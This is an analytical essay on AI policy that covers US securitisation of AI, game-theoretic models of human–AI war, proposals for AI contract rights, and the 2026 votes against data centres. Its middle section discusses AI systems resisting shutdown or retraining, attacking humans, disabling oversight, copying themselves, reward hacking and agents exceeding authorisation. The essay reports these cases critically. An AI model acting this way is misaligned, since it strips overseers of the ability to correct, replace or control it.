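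Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. Its task is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, as quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He added that coming second would increase the risks from America's adversaries and that being first would make it easier to deal with them. Clayton combines the two columns of the table by treating AI as dangerous and winning the race as the way to handle the danger.

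The announcement had a speaker with authority, a referent object and a threat, but the measures were much more ordinary. The Force has 120 days to write a report on risks, opportunities and the government's role. The report would be due around the start of February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the Force will review how the government learns about hacks and other failures, and suggest better responses using powers that agencies already have.

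The Justice Department followed by announcing its own task force on 5 November. The task force will coordinate prosecutions of people who misuse AI, and ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that prosecutors must notify it of their cases when it asks. They can skip this step in an emergency, and the memo that created the task force doesn't give them any new crimes to charge. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's impact as still unclear.

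None of this suspends an ordinary rule. Stronger language about AI has not always brought stronger measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the language of Biden's 2023 order as risk-based, yet Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report on their largest training runs. Trump, who revoked that order on returning to office, describes AI in more dramatic terms but has mostly asked companies to cooperate voluntarily.

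One possible explanation is that officials are using the security argument to avoid oversight instead. The officer at the town meeting used it to get rid of a review, and the administration similarly argues that strict oversight would weaken the United States against China. An exemption from rules can be an exceptional measure too. But declining to regulate an industry is a normal position in American politics, and Trump has taken it towards many industries that nobody connects with national survival, so it is hard to attribute much of AI's exemption to the security argument.

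Bigo's focus on institutions gives more cause for concern, because the choice of Clayton could matter even if nobody declares an emergency. An intelligence chief now coordinates how the government deals with consumers, religious groups and companies on AI, and his agencies are used to working with classified information. But Clayton is not a typical intelligence chief. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he spent more than two decades at a law firm and then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. The Force's other leaders include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. The government would probably have picked different people if it had wanted only a security body.

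This looks like a securitising move that hasn't yet led to exceptional measures. It is harder to say whether the audience has accepted it. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the AI companies' dealings over the past two years, which would be ordinary politics. The Task Force's report should be more informative about securitisation. Proposals to classify AI research, give the government compulsory access to models or exempt data centres from environmental law would be evidence of full securitisation.

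### What the security argument gains and costs

Security arguments get a government's attention. In 1946 Congress settled who would control atomic energy, within a year of the public learning about the atomic bomb. Trump's June order gave federal agencies 30 and 60 days to improve their cyber defences, which are short deadlines by government standards. Security arguments also make money easier to find. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, and it is hard to imagine Congress spending that on physics for its own sake.

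Secrecy is the most obvious drawback, though it isn't always a mistake. If the NSA published its test for advanced models, companies could tune a model to stay just below the threshold. But outside researchers can't check whether a secret test measures anything dangerous, and if it doesn't, the public may not find out until something goes wrong. The Atomic Energy Act had a similar weakness, since it kept information from the scientists best placed to spot the government's errors.

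Projects treated as a matter of national survival also tend to get less scrutiny, because a legislator who asks about the budget or a citizen who opposes the project can look disloyal.

Treating AI as a matter of national survival may do its most serious harm to international cooperation. When a president tells Americans that everything depends on winning, the Chinese government hears it too and has to plan for the possibility that he means it. Trump said on 29 September that he didn't want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews, four days after the two countries had agreed to a dialogue about it. A leader can reverse a remark like that, but doing so is harder once he has persuaded voters that the other country threatens their survival.

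Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather have governments manage AI as a risk and gradually move it into ordinary politics. They acknowledge that constant talk of risk can make people feel permanently insecure and start policing their own behaviour. A more practical objection is that ordinary politics may be too slow if AI improves as quickly as its makers expect.

Ordinary law can be fast, though, if legislators prepare it in advance. In March 2019, after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, aviation regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days. They already had the power to ground an unsafe aircraft and inspectors who understood the evidence, so they didn't need to claim that the nation was in danger. If regulators had similar powers over AI systems that escape their tests, governments would have less reason to reach for emergency measures after the next break-in. Some threats,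 such as the theft of a model that could help design a weapon, may still justify secrecy and unusual powers. Congress could give those powers an expiry date, so that their supporters would have to justify them again in public after a few years.

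## Could humans and AI systems be driven into conflict?

American officials who call AI a matter of national survival usually have another country in mind as the enemy, but the idea that machines could be the enemy is much older. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper that machines were evolving faster than people and would eventually rule them. He called for immediate "war to the death" against them, though it is hard to tell how serious he was. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis was serious when he forecast, in *The Artilect War* (2005), a war among humans over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than themselves. He expected billions of deaths and thought the opponents of such machines would strike first, while they still could.

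More recent authors have asked whether humans and AI systems might fight each other directly. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complained that writers on AI risk had neglected the possibility that an AI would try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. In this kind of argument, conflict can start even if neither side hates the other and both would be better off at peace.

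All of this is theory, with no direct data behind it, because no AI system has ever been in a position to fight a war against humanity. The numbers in the examples below only illustrate the reasoning.

### Why two sides fight when peace is better

War destroys things that both sides want, so two sides that reason well should usually prefer a deal. The political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why they sometimes fight anyway in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Goldstein applies Fearon's account to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

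Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1. War would destroy a share *d* of it, and the winner would take the rest. If A's chance of winning is *p*, then

A expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

If the sides are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, each can expect war to leave it with 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total, on average. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives one side between 0.4 and 0.6. Such a range always exists, and its width equals the share that war would destroy.

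The deal can still fail if the sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks its own chance of winning is 70%, each expects 0.56 from war, and no split of 1 can give both that much. They could compare evidence, but each has a reason to bluff, and a side that reveals a secret weapon to prove its strength may lose the advantage of having it.

Two sides that agree on all the facts may also fight if one of them is getting stronger. Suppose A and B must divide something worth 1 this year and again next year, and a war this year would settle both divisions. A has a 90% chance of winning a war now but only 10% next year. After accounting for the costs of war, attacking now gives A an expected 0.72 a year, or 1.44 in total. If A waits, B could expect 0.72 from a war next year, so A can expect to keep at most 0.28 that year. Even if B gave A everything this year, A would end up with only 1.28.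 B could promise to be generous next year, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

A therefore launches a *preventive attack*, striking now because it expects its rival to be too strong later. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, and some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 to prevent Russia from overtaking it. If the shift were smaller, and A's chance of winning fell only to 60%, B could offer A up to 1.68 over the two years, and both could do better than by fighting.

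### Bargaining with something unfamiliar

Goldstein thinks disagreements about strength and shifts in power would both be unusually severe between humans and AI. Countries that go to war have often fought before, and each knows roughly what weapons the other has bought. Nobody has such a record for AI, and we can't work out the chance of winning a war from a score on a multiple-choice test. People who assume that AI will always be an obedient tool may put their chance of victory near 100% and see no reason to bargain.

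AI systems could also become more powerful very quickly, especially if they help design their successors. Goldstein adds that AI systems sometimes gain abilities suddenly as developers use more data and computing power, though other researchers argue that some of these apparent jumps come from how people score the tests. If their power grows gradually, Fearon's work suggests humans and AI systems may be able to renegotiate as it grows.

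Some compromises would change who wins the next dispute. Fearon's example is the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whichever country holds it, so neither Israel nor Syria could safely concede it. An off-switch poses the same problem, because an AI that accepted one would lose its means of enforcing the rest of the deal.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit once it began. Armies have often respected lines that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the taboo on poison gas, partly because each side could answer a violation in kind. But an AI may have no civilians or cities, and its data centres may be in human cities. He suggests publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a cluster of computers, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. Alternatively, he suggests giving AI systems a state of their own somewhere like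 Antarctica. A territory might give both sides a border to respect, but it would also give AI systems a base to fight from.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib turned part of this reasoning into a formal game in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026). The two players are "humans" and "AIs." The AIs have goals that differ at least partly from those of humans, can anticipate what others will do, and are moderately powerful, which here means that humans can't reliably control them but the AIs can't be sure of defeating humans either.

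The conflict starts from ordinary commercial incentives. The law treats AI systems as property, and a company whose system shares 40% of its goals will replace that system with one that shares 80%. A system can't achieve its goals once the company switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. The police and perhaps the army would help the company, so the system has a reason to treat all of humanity as its opponent. The company gets most of the benefit of replacing the system, but everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

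Each player can either attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals. For humans that includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

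This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between two countries racing to build AI. Attacking earns either side 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. Mutual attack has the lowest combined payoff in Salib and Goldstein's table, though they describe it as the worst result for everyone. Each side does worst when it stays peaceful and the other attacks, so neither can safely wait.

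Salib and Goldstein state the assumptions behind their payoffs: an attacker can gain a lot, fighting destroys value, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one. They acknowledge that other games might fit, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. So the model can't establish that conflict is the likely outcome. If a lone attacker got 2,900 instead of 5,000, perhaps because the defenders would destroy much of what it wanted to seize, each side would do better to leave a peaceful opponent alone.

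The word "attack" also covers very different actions, including retiring or retraining an AI model. Companies already do both routinely, and nobody calls it war, because the models are too weak to do much about it.

### Contracts instead of punishment

Salib and Goldstein argue that legal punishment wouldn't deter AIs from attacking humans, because the AIs already expect humans to destroy them and have nothing left to lose.

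Another option is to give AIs a right not to be needlessly deleted or reprogrammed. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans respond by exploiting the AIs instead of destroying them, and the AIs get 1,500 while humans get 3,500. The AIs would get only 1,000 by rebelling, so they obey. But the right works only if the AIs get more than 1,000 and humans get more than 3,000, which is impossible if there is less than 4,000 to share. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right would work. The right also reduces humans' own payoff, so the AIs have reason to expect humans to revoke it one day.

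Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce small contracts by making either side pay for breaking them. For example, an AI could agree to design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it liked.

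In the model, each such trade gives each side 3, while an attack gives the attacker at most 5,000. But trading can continue indefinitely, whereas an attack ends it. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get by attacking.

That last step is weaker than it looks. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth only a fraction *δ* of the one before, even an endless series adds up to

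3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *δ*)

This exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. So if either side thinks the relationship has more than a 0.06% chance of ending after each trade, no number of trades is enough. That limit is fairly loose if the two sides trade daily, since it allows about a 20% chance of breakdown a year, but if they trade monthly it allows less than 1%. The model also fixes a lone attacker's payoff at 5,000, although trade is supposed to make both sides richer, which would leave more to seize.

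Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that both sides attacking remains a stable outcome even if trade is very valuable. Giving AIs rights turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each side should trade only if it is confident enough that the other will. If continued trade is worth 10,000 to each side, an AI needs to think there is at least a 17% chance that humans will keep trading. If it is worth 5,100, the AI needs to be 91% sure. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would itself help by signaling that humans intend to cooperate.

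They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of countries also link trade to less conflict. But Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914. All this evidence also concerns humans, who share needs and weaknesses that an AI may not have.

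### Superintelligence in a world at war

Salib and Goldstein would change the law within countries, whereas Elias Carayannis and John Draper would start with relations between them. *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty to constrain the risk of war from a militarised artificial superintelligence* (2022) argues that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous if it arrived while war was still normal. A state might use the superintelligence to fight for global domination, or the superintelligence might do so on its own behalf. Carayannis and Draper propose a treaty in which all countries would agree to end existing wars and start no new ones, together with a convention on cyberweapons and AI.

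Countries have made similar promises before. Most of the world's powers renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, and the UN Charter has restricted the use of force since 1945. A treaty also wouldn't bind a superintelligence that had its own reasons to fight. A treaty would need inspections and penalties to solve the commitment problem among states, and Carayannis and Draper can't assume governments would accept those when they have so often refused them.

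Still, their concern about the setting usefully adds to the two-player models. A country at war has good reasons to connect AI to its weapons and to skip tests that would delay deployment. An AI that later turned against people would then have more weapons to use. Keeping AI away from weapons would reduce that danger even if a universal peace treaty is impossible.

### Where the argument could fail

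The argument that humans and AI systems could be driven into conflict assumes that AI systems have goals of their own, that these goals conflict with ours, that each side can disable the other, and that neither can bind itself to a deal.

Salib and Goldstein say a system has a goal if it acts in ways that tend to bring about a particular result, whether or not it has feelings. They cite experiments in which some AI models, after learning that developers planned to replace them with systems that had different goals, tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves elsewhere. But in the main study they cite, researchers had given the models their objectives for the test. The results are evidence that a system with a goal may resist anything that gets in its way, but much weaker evidence that AI systems will develop lasting goals that nobody gave them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face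 in July 2026 exceeded what their developers had authorised, but that doesn't show they had any aim beyond the test.

Even if AI systems do have lasting goals, a well-aligned one, meaning one that wants what people want, has no reason to fight them. It could accept replacement by a better system because the replacement would serve the same ends. The alignment needn't be perfect. If an AI valued a gain to humans 70% as much as a gain to itself, the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's table would give it no reason to attack, whether or not humans did. Mutual peace would be worth 3,000 + 2,100 = 5,100 to it, more than the 5,000 it would get by attacking. If humans attacked, giving way would be worth 3,500 to it and fighting back only 1,700.

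Salib and Goldstein accept that their model applies only to misaligned systems. They expect such systems to be common, because developers shape an AI's goals indirectly by rewarding behaviour and can reward the wrong thing. In a well-known example, an AI that was supposed to win a boat race learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points. They also note that AI systems perfectly aligned with rival groups of people would inherit those groups' conflicts.

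The assumption that each side can disable the other holds only for a certain range of AI abilities. People can switch off a weak system. A far stronger one would not need to bargain, because it could win with little loss to itself. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would make no difference in that case, but they think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before it had nothing to gain from trade.

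Salib and Goldstein's reason is *comparative advantage*. A tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at every task, but had too few computer chips, might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for something more valuable. Salib and Goldstein admit that if the AI were instead short of energy, which people also need, it might seize the power supply and let people starve.

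Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people could live on what they earned. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but most farmers stopped keeping them. And a stronger side may prefer to take what it wants rather than trade for it. European colonists in North America bought furs from Native peoples for generations, but took their land once they wanted it more than the furs.

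The assumption that neither side can bind itself may also be too pessimistic. Humans have constitutions and independent courts that make it harder for a government to break its word. Developers might one day be able to inspect an AI's workings well enough to confirm that it will keep a promise, which nobody can do with a foreign leader. They can't do this reliably yet.

Treating all AIs as a single player also makes the danger look greater. Identical copies might act together, as Salib and Goldstein suggest, but AI systems with different goals would have the same trouble trusting one another as trusting humans, and some might side with humans. Goldstein proposes building AI systems in many different ways to make it harder for them to coordinate.

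The most serious objection to Salib and Goldstein's solution is that giving AI systems rights could make unsafe ones more powerful. An AI that could own property might save its earnings and spend them on weapons or on making itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein would deny an AI any right to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its activities private, and would let it keep its other rights only if it didn't use its wealth to become more dangerous. But to enforce those conditions, humans would have to be stronger than the AI, and confiscating its property might provoke the attack they were trying to prevent.

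They reply that rights would do more good than harm overall. They argue that rights can't make things worse if an AI is already overwhelmingly strong, and that an AI that needs only some extra money to become dangerous was never really weak, since it might have got the money by persuading people to help. This comes close to excluding the problem by how it defines "weak". An AI that might find money illegally, while the police and its owner try to stop it, is less dangerous than one with a bank account and a court to protect it.

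### What hostility would add

In these models, people delete an AI to use its computers for something else, whether or not they dislike it. Hostility could still affect the outcome by changing what each side expects from the other. In the version where trade is worth 10,000, an AI that put the chance of human cooperation at 50% should trade. If widespread hatred of AI led it to lower that estimate to 10%, it should attack.

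Goldstein thinks hostility could also start a conflict in ways the bargaining model doesn't cover. Some scholars believe Argentina's rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 to distract people from problems at home. AI could be a tempting scapegoat for a government facing high unemployment, because it isn't human and might really have taken some of the jobs. He also compares AI's rise to ethnic conflicts in which people turned violent when they feared losing their safety or status.

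Existing experiments offer only slight support for the idea that hostility toward AI could lead to conflict. People see human-looking or autonomous machines as somewhat more threatening, but that hasn't consistently made them want bans, and questionnaire answers are weak evidence of whether people would start a war. Hostility could also prevent a conflict if voters who disliked AI stopped companies from building systems strong enough to fight.

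Treating AIs more kindly isn't always safer for humans in these models, either. When AIs have a right not to be deleted, humans are safe only while they exploit the AIs. If humans became kinder and left the AIs alone, the AIs could get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking, compared with 3,000 by staying at peace. Salib and Goldstein call this result strange, and it is one of their reasons for preferring contracts.

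Public hostility toward AI would probably affect lawmaking first. Contract and property rights for AI would help only if legislators granted them and voters left them in place for many years. Few of the Americans Dreksler and colleagues surveyed wanted to give AI citizenship or a vote, even if it had feelings. Salib and Goldstein don't ask for either, though a paper Goldstein wrote alone suggests citizenship as one way to keep the peace. But if people were losing their jobs to AI, a politician could easily campaign against letting it have bank accounts. An AI that could follow the news would then have good reason to doubt that its rights would last.

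Researchers could test a small part of the theory now. They could give AI agents a long task in a simulation, announce that a different system will replace them, and promise a random half guaranteed computing time to finish the task if they cooperate. If Salib and Goldstein are right, the agents given this promise should resist less, unless they have seen the researchers break such promises before. But the agents might be imitating stories about AI from their training data, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about a system with real power.

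## Public acceptance and the American vote on data centres

If hostility to AI affects lawmaking first, American local government is a good place to look for evidence. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in all but one. Half of American adults use chatbots, so plenty of the people who voted against local data centres probably use AI themselves.

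### Use, tolerance and approval

*Public acceptance* is people's willingness to let others build and use a technology. Researchers look for it in polls, votes and local decisions, but these can measure use, tolerance or approval. *Use* is behaviour and may be involuntary. For example, a nurse may work with an AI system only because her hospital bought one. *Tolerance* means not trying to stop a technology, whatever one thinks of it. *Approval* means thinking it is good on the whole.

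People can use AI every day and still oppose the data centre down the road, or the whole industry, just as someone who flies abroad every summer may campaign against a new runway behind his house. A large number of users is therefore weak evidence of public support. Many other people disapprove of AI but tolerate it, in the sense that they have never tried to stop any of it, so a poll showing disapproval is weak evidence that anyone will turn up to a council meeting to object.

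### From zoning disputes to elections

People did turn up to oppose data centres. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, has tracked local opposition since 2023, and its counts appear in Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). Between May 2024 and March 2025, opponents blocked six projects and delayed ten, worth $64 billion altogether. Between March and June 2025, they blocked or delayed projects at nearly four times that monthly rate, blocking eight and delaying nine, worth $98 billion altogether.

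Some of the increase must come from the building boom, because more proposals give people more to oppose. Miquel Vila, who wrote the report, acknowledged this and added that press attention may also encourage opposition. American spending on data-centre construction had passed the 2024 total by August 2025, so it was growing fast, but by much less than fourfold. The dollar figures also make the opponents look more successful than they were, since more than half of these projects were only delayed. For example, the county paused a $17 billion development near Atlanta by imposing a 180-day moratorium.

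The Week's *The data center backlash* reports that at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion fell through in the first three months of 2026. It also reports a Gallup poll in which 71% of people, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, didn't want a data centre in their area. Other pollsters got similar results with different questions. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) cites an August survey by the news site Heatmap that put opposition at 75%. Six in ten people told Pew they wouldn't be comfortable with a new data centre nearby, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). People often oppose prisons and motorways near their homes too, so none of these figures shows how much of the opposition is specific to AI.

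Local politicians began losing their jobs over data centres. In Prince William County, Virginia, disputes about them had led to recalls, resignations and primary defeats by the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In Festus, Missouri, voters removed the council members who had approved a $6 billion project. In November 2025, after six increases in household bills in two years, Georgia elected two Democrats to the commission that regulates its electricity company (Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast, *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers*, 2025).

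State governments moved more cautiously. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium, and according to MultiState, communities across the country are turning to local ballots instead. In an early example, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require a public vote before the city creates large tax-incentive districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The measure gives residents control over subsidies but doesn't prohibit any building.

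The most surprising change came in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had predicted that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* credits the campaign group Public Citizen with finding that the state was still issuing some permits, after which Texas shut down its automatic permit system. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, describe a pause on connecting new data centres to the power grid during an energy audit. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said his pause existed "in name only" and promised a real moratorium.

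### The vote of 3 November

All 41 results are now in, and voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 cases, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counts 45 measures, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* cites a count of 47. The totals seem to differ partly because trackers define a single measure differently. WOWO reports votes in 18 Ohio communities where Ballotpedia counts 21 measures. One of those communities, Wilmington, voted on four separate zoning changes, which accounts for the whole difference if every other community had one measure. Every tracker shows voters choosing restrictions almost everywhere, with the same one exception.

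The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which has about 800 people and a data centre already in progress. Its voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects. Trish (2026) explains in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* that local leaders persuaded voters that restrictions would cost the town revenue.

The successful measures differed a great deal in strength:

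- Urbana and Hubbard, both in Ohio, banned data centres with 76% and 77% of the vote.
- Trenton, Ohio, banned those that need more than 25 megawatts of power, with 80%.
- One Kansas measure banned for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.
- Oxford County, Maine, adopted a 180-day moratorium, with 76%.
- Voters in Morgan, Illinois, advised county officials to impose restrictions, with 88%, but advice isn't binding.

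Conservative Edgewater, Florida, and liberal Alhambra, California, both voted for data centre bans. Slade and colleagues, who work for an advocacy outlet, report that about 77% of roughly 266,000 votes across all the measures favoured restrictions.

That 77% is a poor estimate of national opinion, though. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) notes that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures. Most of the votes therefore took place where opponents were already organised. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55% of adults across Ohio opposed a data centre in their own community, a much smaller majority than the 70% to 87% by which many Ohio measures passed.

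The votes will also stop fewer data centres than the margins suggest. Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, and WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that those with permits should go ahead mostly as planned. State law often protects projects that a town has already approved. According to National Law Review, limits on new construction also make existing data centres more valuable by reducing competition, so the owners of the largest existing sites may benefit.

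### Did data centres decide the election?

Democrats won Congress on the same day, along with the governorships of Texas and Georgia. In Texas, Hinojosa won an office that no Democrat had held for 31 years. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms, who had also called for a pause on construction, ended more than two decades of Republican control. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" one.

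Voters can call several issues crucial, so those figures don't show how many would have voted differently without this one. According to the Free Press Journal, the 56% covers AI and data centres together, so someone who feared losing her job to AI but didn't care about data centres could have given the same answer as someone worried about their effect on her electricity bill.

Other surveys found that data centres mattered much less to voters than the cost of living. In *The Receipts*, Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) polled 3,000 midterm voters and found that inflation was their strongest motive, though healthcare, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also mattered. In Marquette's polling, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but cared more about the cost of living, immigration and the economy. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Electricity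 bills are part of the cost of living, so these explanations overlap.

Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and voted Republican anyway, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The issue mattered to these voters, but not enough to change their choice of party. Ballot measures let them vote on data centres without having to choose between parties, which is probably why the measures passed so easily in conservative towns.

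Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had promised a national moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. But the count leaves out candidates who made the same promise and lost, and Democrats were gaining seats for other reasons. Isolating the effect would require comparing districts that had a disputed data centre with similar districts that didn't, to see whether the first group swung further.

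Leading the Future, a network of political groups funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, spent millions of dollars on races around the country. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) both conclude that it had little to show for the money. Elon Musk spent at least $474 million, but on Republicans and conservative groups as well as pro-AI candidates, so most of it can't count as spending on AI. An opposition group claims that companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The defeats don't prove that the spending was useless, because donors often put money into races they expect to be close, and some of their candidates might have lost by more without it.

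### What opponents object to

At a town meeting, a dairy farmer worried about water and a pharmacist worried about what the computers might do. Both would have voted for a ban on data centres, and their ballots would not have shown why.

Money seems to be the most common complaint. In Ohio, people told WVXU's reporter that they were already making hard choices and feared what they would have to give up if electricity bills kept rising. Data centres are only one cause of the increases, since utilities are also replacing old equipment and protecting power lines against storms and wildfires. But people who can't pay their bills can object to a large new customer on the same grid without knowing exactly how much it adds.

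People cite noise, pollution and water nearly as often. Slade and colleagues report that 72% of respondents in a Gallup poll cited environmental or quality-of-life concerns. A CBS poll from earlier in 2026 also found that people's doubts stemmed from concerns about the environment and local resources, although more people thought a data centre would be good for local tax revenue than bad. So at least some people oppose a data centre even though they believe their town would gain financially.

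Others object to how officials made the decision. Angela Huffman, who organised against a project in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told WOWO that she doesn't oppose AI or development, but that companies get tax incentives while residents get little say. Voters in Piqua banned data centres and recalled three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta. Black activists in Memphis and elsewhere demanded a say years before the midterms, because companies often put polluting facilities in their neighbourhoods without asking. These cases fit the view that people resist when they are excluded from a decision, although all of these communities also had material losses to worry about.

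Opposition to AI itself also plays a part. Most voters in the CBS exit poll thought AI did more harm than good, and these voters opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs. Brookings calls them a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future. The causation could also run the other way, since people kept awake by a data centre's cooling fans may come to dislike AI.

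OpenAI is about to test one of these explanations. On 5 November, it promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need, and to add environmental protections. If bills are the main problem and people believe the promise, opposition should fall where the company keeps it, but opposition should hardly change if people distrust the firms or fear AI.

Outside the United States, data centres have sometimes been restricted for engineering reasons, without a vote or a settled public view of AI. Data centres used about a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, and by then the grid operator had largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin because it was worried about power shortages.

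### Which rules people want

Surveys usually ask about one thing at a time, so people can say yes to everything. A *conjoint experiment* makes them choose between packages whose features vary randomly and independently, which lets researchers work out how much each feature affects the choice.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used this method with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each about workplaces, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people from AI's harms or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. People chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

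Safety mattered most. People chose proposals with that aim about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% of the time compared with 44%. This understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, and a safety proposal facing another one wins half the time whatever people think. If *x* is the share who chose safety when the alternative was innovation, then

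0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *x* = 0.56, so *x* ≈ 0.6.

Three people in five is a clear preference but not an overwhelming one. By the same calculation, only about 53% chose government over firms when the two proposals differed on that point, and about as many chose international rules over national ones. Those averages also hide differences between countries:

| | Aim | Who writes the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
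| **Brazil** | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| **China** | No clear preference | Government | National |
| **Germany** | Safety | Government | International |
| **India** | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| **South Africa** | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| **United Kingdom** | Safety | Government | International |
| **United States** | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

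Only people in the two countries whose cooperation would matter most to an international agreement have no preference for international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that American policy, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to companies, is the furthest from what the public wants, including the American public. They are right that people want more emphasis on safety and less left to companies. But the proposals didn't include trade-offs, and people might give up some safety to get a cure for a disease sooner or to keep China from taking the lead.

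Support for regulation in general didn't depend on left–right ideology or trust in government. It was higher among people who thought AI was risky and among those who knew more about it. These findings make it harder to dismiss the demand for rules as party politics or ignorance.

German data suggest that politics matters a little. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people. It used a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that links related survey answers and gives the probability of each one once the linked answers are known. Overall, 90% wanted legal requirements for AI, including 94% of people who intended to vote for the left and 88% of those who favoured the right. Even among people who thought the European Union's planned AI rules were too strict, 73% wanted legal requirements.

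The network can't show what causes what, because software inferred its arrows from a single survey and the researchers had ruled out some directions in advance. People's opinions of the European rules also deserve caution, since only 23% had heard of the rules but 92% gave an opinion on them.

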